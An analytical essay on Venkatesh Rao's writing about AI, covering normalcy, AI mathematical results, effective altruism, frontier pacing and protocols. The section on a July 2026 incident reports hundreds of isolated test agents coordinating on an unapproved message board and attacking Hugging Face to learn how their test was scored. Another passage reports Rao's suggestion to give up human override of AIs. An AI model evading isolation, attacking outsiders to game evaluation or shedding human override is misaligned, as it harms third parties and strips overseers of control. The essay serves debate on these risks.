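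He expects people to get used to AI, as they have to flying at 40,000 feet. He bases this on two ideas he published on Ribbonfarm in 2012. In "Welcome to the Future Nauseous" he described a "manufactured normalcy field", the designs, habits and metaphors that let people use new technology while feeling that little has changed. An airline passenger, for example, sits in a chair, watches a film and hardly experiences flight. The second idea is Hall's Law, named after the gunmaker John Hall. It is Rao's conjecture that the complexity of goods that factories could mass-produce doubled about every ten years from the 1820s to around 1960. Most products of that exponential growth are now too familiar to notice.

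Rao later added a generational explanation. In *We Are the Robots*, he argues that people form their sense of what a human being is between about 15 and 35, partly by comparing themselves with the machines around them. Machines that unsettle parents therefore seem natural to their children, though many young people turn against technology if it appears to be making the world worse. He told Sheffield that AI had already begun to seem banal. He uses it to identify cheap electronic parts from a photograph, and his wife consults it about face creams. His account is a plausible forecast of how people will feel, but it has little bearing on whether they will be safe, since people also got used to asbestos.

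### Two results from 2026

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but their worst-case running time still grew like 2 to the power *cn*, for some constant *c* above zero. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this was true of every possible method. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation found by AI. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

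This is hard to describe as artificial time attached to a human mind, since no human mind took part in the central step. Rao could correctly reply that the model learned its mathematics from people and that people can now use the algorithm. But a researcher who learns from teachers and publishes a theorem isn't an attachment to the readers. The other half of his 2021 essay, which said machines would go beyond human experience by generating their own, fits this case better. Mathematics is a natural place for that to happen because a computer can check a proof. The success of this half of the essay undermines his image of AI as a prosthetic.

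Measuring AI by time is also less reassuring than the title "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" implies. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* already counts speed as one form of superintelligence, describing a system that can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. Rao measures stored experience rather than speed, but a tireless mathematician with a thousand years of experience would worry the same people for the same reasons.

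The second result comes from the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored about 21% and Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at a high effort setting.

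Mediocre Computing fits this evidence better than Rao's other pictures of AI. A system that matches a professional on two projects in five and falls short on the rest is doing ordinary work unevenly, as he said it would. But he also expected that AI might settle at a level below people or only slightly above them. The speed of the rise is harder to reconcile with that, and the 3-SAT algorithm is more than slightly above. Mediocrity still works as a description of AI's starting point, a broad and fumbling competence with room to grow, and his critics could accept that description without giving up any of their fears.

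### Mitochondria and motorcycles

Rao had already reversed the picture of attachment in September, the month before the 3-SAT result. In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) compares the arrival of AI to the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago. A simple cell formed a permanent partnership with a bacterium that was unusually good at producing energy, and the bacterium's descendants became mitochondria. During the same long transition, the genetic material became enclosed in a nucleus. In Rao's comparison, AI is the nucleus of human culture and people are the mitochondria.

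He compares this change of viewpoint to Copernicus's, and complains that people argue about whether AI will be good or bad before they have worked out what it is. They still picture an artificial brain in a box, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The AI that arrived instead grew out of the books, jokes, arguments and computer code that people had left on the internet, and it still depends on human networks. *AI in World Machine Theory* also places generative AI on the boundary between non-living and living processes. Neither description fits well with the comparison to a camera.

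The comparison explains the 3-SAT result better than artificial time does, because a nucleus isn't an accessory. It is also more alarming than Rao allows. Mitochondria descend from organisms that lived independently, but they can't survive outside the cell, and most of their ancestors' genes have disappeared or moved to the nucleus. Rao says the prospect for humans isn't obviously good or bad, and he suspects, without arguing for it, that some future of this kind is unavoidable. Someone who fears that people will gradually lose control to AI could use the same diagram.

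Rao hasn't settled on this image either. In October 2026 he published "On Learning to Ride Your Brain", whose subtitle calls the brain a bicycle and AI a motorcycle, so the image has a rider again. An earlier thread, *like riding an ai bicycle*, used the bicycle to make a more radical suggestion. Some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot can fly them without a computer, and Rao expected such trade-offs to become more common. He thought people should give up manual override and authority over AIs and let them evolve "as our equals". That is a strange proposal for an instrument, and it assumes that the AIs would treat people as equals in return.

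The day after the motorcycle essay, Rao returned to explaining the fear of AI. *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026) compares AI panic to the economic beliefs that came before capitalism. Mercantilists thought wealth was a fixed stock of land and precious metal, so one country could gain only at another's expense. Drawing on the historian Joyce Appleby, Rao argues that capitalism began when people discovered they could create wealth as well as capture it. He thinks those who panic about AI are making the mercantilists' mistake about intelligence. He may be right about people who feel that every clever machine makes them stupider. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a fixed supply of intelligence, only on two parties with different goals and some things they can't both have, such as electricity or control of a government.

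## Rao on AI safety politics and slowing development

Rao also has a political quarrel with the AI safety world, over who should steer the technology and how fast it should move. The subtitle of *EA Safety*, "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems", adapts a programmers' joke about people who reach for a clever tool and end up with an extra problem. Rao finds it reasonable to give effectively, reason clearly and prevent catastrophes, and he doesn't accuse anyone of bad intentions. He asks how a movement with these aims came to produce so much strange thinking and behaviour.

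### Doubt inside the model

Rao answers that two habits reinforce each other. People in the EA formation reason about morality abstractly and formally, with little use of observation, and claim that their reasoning covers everything. They also feel a strong duty to act on their conclusions. Such reasoning could do little harm in a school of philosophers, but the EA formation exists to redirect careers, institutions and money.

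According to Rao, its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, for example by saying they are 60% confident rather than 80%. They are much less ready to question the model's assumptions about what counts as value, which futures matter, what evidence to accept, or who is entitled to set priorities. Doing so might mean admitting that another moral tradition, or someone's practical knowledge, includes something their framework can't represent.

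Rao writes that "genuine pluralism begins where commensuration fails". Commensuration means putting different things on one scale. Suppose an analyst compares malaria nets with repairs to a village temple, and the villagers refuse to put a price on the temple. The analyst could still estimate a price from what they have given up for it in the past. Rao thinks effective altruists nearly always do this, treating the refusal as a gap that better analysis will fill. He would take the refusal as a sign that the method has reached its limit.

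This complaint is much older than his interest in AI safety. His 2010 Ribbonfarm essay "A Big Little Idea Called Legibility" summarised *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James Scott. In one of Scott's examples, German forestry officials who wanted predictable timber yields cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, which were easy to count. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the clearing had destroyed much of what kept the soil fertile. Scott calls a system legible when an administrator can understand it from above. In Rao's account, planners fail to understand something complicated, decide that it is irrational, and replace it with something simpler that fits their measures.

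Unlike someone who only estimates probabilities, though, the foresters had the power to cut down the forest. Scott thought the worst disasters also required a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. So the comparison with effective altruism depends on how much power the movement has and whether anyone can stop it from acting on a bad model. Rao says the movement's power is growing in "somewhat alarming ways".

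### How effective altruists handle doubt

Some of the movement's own researchers have written about exactly this kind of doubt. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered what to do when a scientific argument gives a tiny probability of disaster. The argument may be wrong, so the full probability of a disaster X has two parts, where A means that the argument is sound:

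P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety study estimates the risk of some experiment at one in a billion, and one such study in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the risk is one in a thousand when the study is mistaken, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the study is mistaken.

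That answers the claim that effective altruists never consider such doubt. But Rao could also cite the formula in support of his criticism. If the argument is unsound, nobody has a model for calculating P(X | not A), so that number is a guess, and the doubt has become one more term in the equation.

His criticism fits the work on moral uncertainty even better. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), propose that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should multiply each theory's score for an action by their confidence in the theory and add the results. Someone might have 60% confidence in a theory that scores option A at 10 and option B at 0, and 40% in another that scores them at 0 and 20. Option B wins by 8 to 6. If the second theory's scale were half as large, B would get 4 and A would win. The result depends on how the two scales compare,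 which the theories often don't determine. For such cases the book suggests rescaling the theories so that all the theories' scores vary by the same amount across the options. For theories that only rank options, it suggests a voting rule.

This is what Rao describes, a failure of commensuration treated as a technical problem. That isn't obviously a mistake, because a charity with one budget and two incompatible ideas of the good still has to spend the money. Whatever it does will favour one idea over the other to some degree, even if it never names an exchange rate between them. Rao's better point is that a compromise that is tolerable for one charity's budget may be a poor basis for deciding humanity's priorities.

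Worldview diversification comes closer to what Rao wants. Holden Karnofsky proposed it in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of effective altruist causes. A funder gives separate shares of its money to different outlooks, such as one that cares most about people alive now, one that gives great weight to animals and one that looks to the far future, even if a single calculation would send everything to one of them. Two years earlier, Karnofsky had defended cluster thinking, which limits how much any one argument can affect a decision because the argument may have flaws nobody has noticed. That closely resembles Rao's own view. But worldview diversification doesn't answer his question about who does the prioritising, because the same few people still decide which worldviews get a share.

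Connor Williams (2026) criticizes the movement on different grounds. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams argues that it is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. More humility about models wouldn't settle this complaint, which is about interests and aims. Rao also seems unlikely to join the humanists. Two days after *EA Safety*, Rao published "Humanism without (All) Humans", accusing Microsoft in the subtitle of backing "an overweening class of bad AI philosophies".

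### The July break-in

A few weeks before *EA Safety*, Rao had made a similar complaint about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published its findings in August, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models with access to a shared board for months, and noticed only after the break-in.

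Rao's commentary at the end of August borrows from two old stories. One is James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty", in which a dull man passes a hospital and imagines himself a great surgeon. Rao uses "the Mitty effect" for cases where a real but slight cue sets off a familiar story, and people then mistake details of the story for evidence. He thinks the agents did this first. They wrongly decided that the scoring system would reject a correct answer unless they had reached it in the approved way, and hundreds of them organised themselves around this theory.

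Rao sees the same thing in the people who wrote about the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the episode as the rise and fall of civilisations, and compared leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that nothing in the evidence supports describing the agents as excited or frustrated. Rao agrees with Seth, but he thinks calling Patel's account anthropomorphic misses part of the problem. Information really did pass from earlier agents to later ones, much as an inheritance does. The trouble starts when people also take the word "inheritance" to imply mortality and loyalty.

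METR may have been exposed to the same effect. It used AI agents to read a record too large for its staff to read, and warned that these agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

The second story is Isaac Asimov's "Reason", in which a robot comes to worship a space station's energy converter and runs the station perfectly. Its religion is false but produces the right behaviour. Rao warns that safety researchers could be in the robot's position. Isolating agents and distrusting their reports about themselves are sensible precautions, but their success wouldn't prove the theory that inspired them.

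Rao's most useful criticism concerns Mowshowitz, who read the incident as a striking confirmation of rationalist predictions. Mowshowitz treated the agents' correct guesses as evidence of sophisticated reasoning. When they were badly wrong about the scoring, he partly excused them on the grounds that a well-designed test would have worked as they supposed. A theory is hard to prove wrong if either result counts as support for it. Rao wants its defenders to say in advance what would count against it, and he proposes an experiment in which OpenAI fixes its security, then gives a large group of agents difficult tasks and a safe place to leave each other messages. If they organise themselves again, bad security explains how they got out but not why they formed a group.

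Rao is almost as critical of people who think nothing interesting happened. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf blamed OpenAI for running persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment, and argued that words like "rogue" hide this. Rao accepts the facts but replies that an ant trail is more than a chemical spill, even though ants lay it with chemicals.

Rao says the agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent created their own organisation, but that nobody has shown they invented a new final goal. He treats this lack of evidence as a reason for restraint. It is less reassuring than he suggests, because Omohundro and Bostrom warned about harmful steps towards ordinary goals, not newly invented final ones. Attacking an outside company to learn how a test works is close to such a step, whether it results from strategic reasoning or, as Rao suggests is possible,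 from teamwork habits picked up in training.

Hundreds of programs acted on a shared mistake and harmed someone outside the test before anybody stopped them, which is alarming whether or not the programs have an inner life. Rao's explanation of how this could happen does not involve experience. An agent writes down a guess, other agents read it, and the guess changes what they do. In 2022 he had argued that a special fear of AI makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI. But his account of July gives readers good reason to worry about AI systems without raising that question. He can still classify the episode as a normal engineering risk, but that category now includes machines that coordinate, hold theories about their overseers and act on those theories.

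### Slow is smooth

People were already debating whether to slow AI development when news of the incident broke. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, who work on technology policy, describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Then, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress. According to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

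In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks of AI. He had long argued that a careful company could build AI and compete on safety, but he now says that investing in safety isn't enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his two reasons is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in a reply the same day, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

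The next day, Rao (2026) published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", sums up the case. It adapts a maxim from military training, where recruits learn to do a drill slowly and without mistakes because mistakes waste more time than haste saves. By this argument, accelerationists, who want technology to advance as quickly as possible, should want pacing too. Test pilots similarly take a new aircraft a little faster on each flight and study the results in between, since a crash could set the programme back by years.

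Amodei and an accelerationist could therefore support the same policy for a while, but they would stop supporting it at different points. Suppose a serious accident would set AI back two years. For someone who cares only about speed, a 14-day wait before using a new model is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such an accident by about two percentage points, since 14 days is roughly 2% of two years. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have to cut it by about 8 to 12 points. Amodei can accept a longer wait for a smaller reduction because he also counts the harm the accident would do to people.

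Those waiting times come from his own proposals. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait at the end of November before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Until then, it had been unclear what supporters of pacing wanted. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress and restarts it later, perhaps under worse conditions. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as security and institutions improve or fall behind, but Leicht complained that nobody knew how to do this.

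Rao can support any of this without giving up his 2022 position, because engineers slow things down for ordinary reasons. He had said much the same in June 2023, after the *Titan* submersible imploded on a dive to the wreck of the *Titanic*. *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways* (2023), on Deric Bownds's MindBlog, reproduces a passage in which he calls AI risk important when people understand it as something like the risk of a submersible imploding. He dismisses "lurid theological conceptions" of risk and alignment as a basis for managing it. That rules out some arguments for slowing down but leaves room for others.

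His suspicion that intelligence levels off not far above the human range is harder to reconcile with pacing development. If it does level off there, frontier progress will slow on its own, and there will be less need to pace it. He could reply that systems well below the ceiling can still do damage when companies release them too quickly, as the July agents did.

Rao and Amodei also disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because Amodei describes AI risk in terms a control engineer could apply to almost any machine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He says the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

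Other critics worry more about who would control a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call may be sincere and adds that a slower pace would suit the leading companies, which need time to catch up with the consequences of their own models' progress. Both points concern the companies' motives, and they also apply to Rao's version, because AI companies would like a policy that makes AI arrive sooner and more smoothly.

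### Who can be trusted with intelligence

Rao returned to the question of control in October with *Cognitive Mercantilism*. Besides believing that the supply of wealth was fixed, he writes, mercantilists believed that elites must govern the poor because the poor are unruly, that wealth comes from controlling supply, and that most people are good only for farm work. He sees all three beliefs in today's panic about AI, in which people who consider themselves clever don't trust others with powerful tools, try to keep intelligence scarce, and expect automation to leave billions of "useless minds".

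Rao says history went differently with farming. Most people left the land, found other things to do, and had more food than before. He can barely keep a houseplant alive, but he eats better than any peasant. He expects AI to similarly let people who produce little intelligence consume a great deal of it. He also notes that ordinary Britons began working more days a year, perhaps 300 instead of 250, to buy new luxuries such as tea and sugar.

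The comparison works well for appetite but less well for income. People who left farming paid for their food by doing other work, much of which required human thought. If AI can do that work too, people will need something else to sell or some other claim on what the machines produce. There are also reasons to restrict a tool other than contempt for the masses. One reason to keep everyone, including professors, from getting help with a biological weapon is that a few people are dangerous.

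A sceptic could grant much more than Rao does and remain sceptical. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) describes three views common among people in AI safety: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world within years. Williams notes that each view makes claims about direction, speed and scale. Someone can therefore accept that AI is heading that way but doubt that it will get there by 2030. He also thinks it would be wrong to dismiss these views as charlatanism, since some of the field's pioneers and some forecasters with impressive records take them seriously.

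Rao has mostly attacked claims about where AI is heading. In 2022 he called the frightening kind of superintelligence about as likely as ghosts, and in 2026 he explained the fear of it through the psychology of the people who have it. He would be better suited to arguing about how fast AI should be developed, because he has a theory of how people absorb new technology and was writing about why neat plans fail in complicated systems long before most people in AI safety had an audience.

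### Protocols

Rao favours protocols over a master plan. Since 2023 he has led the Summer of Protocols, a research programme that the Ethereum Foundation funds. Its founding essay, "The Unreasonable Sufficiency of Protocols", which Rao wrote with several colleagues, uses the word for codified behaviour that lets many people coordinate, from handwashing in hospitals to the standards for sending data across the internet. Two computers that follow the same protocol can exchange data even if their owners agree on nothing else. This is the attraction for someone who doubts that any group has the right model of AI. People who disagree about whether a machine can want things could still agree on how to report an accident, or on how long to wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

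The preference fits a contrast he drew between Pastoralists and Prometheans in *Breaking Smart*, his 2015 essay series. Pastoralists have a settled idea of the good life and judge technology by whether it suits that idea, while Prometheans let technology change their idea of the good life. Rao sides with the Prometheans, and pacing needn't make him a Pastoralist, since controlling the speed of development doesn't require choosing its outcome. Many longtermists are hard to place because they hope for a vast technological future, which sounds Promethean, but also want to work out in advance which futures are worth having.

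An obvious weakness of protocols is that they can also coordinate harmful work. The agents on the message board made rules for claiming tasks, vetoing steps and telling each other to stop. In July, they used these rules to coordinate hundreds of participants, who had no common supervisor, in an attack on Hugging Face.
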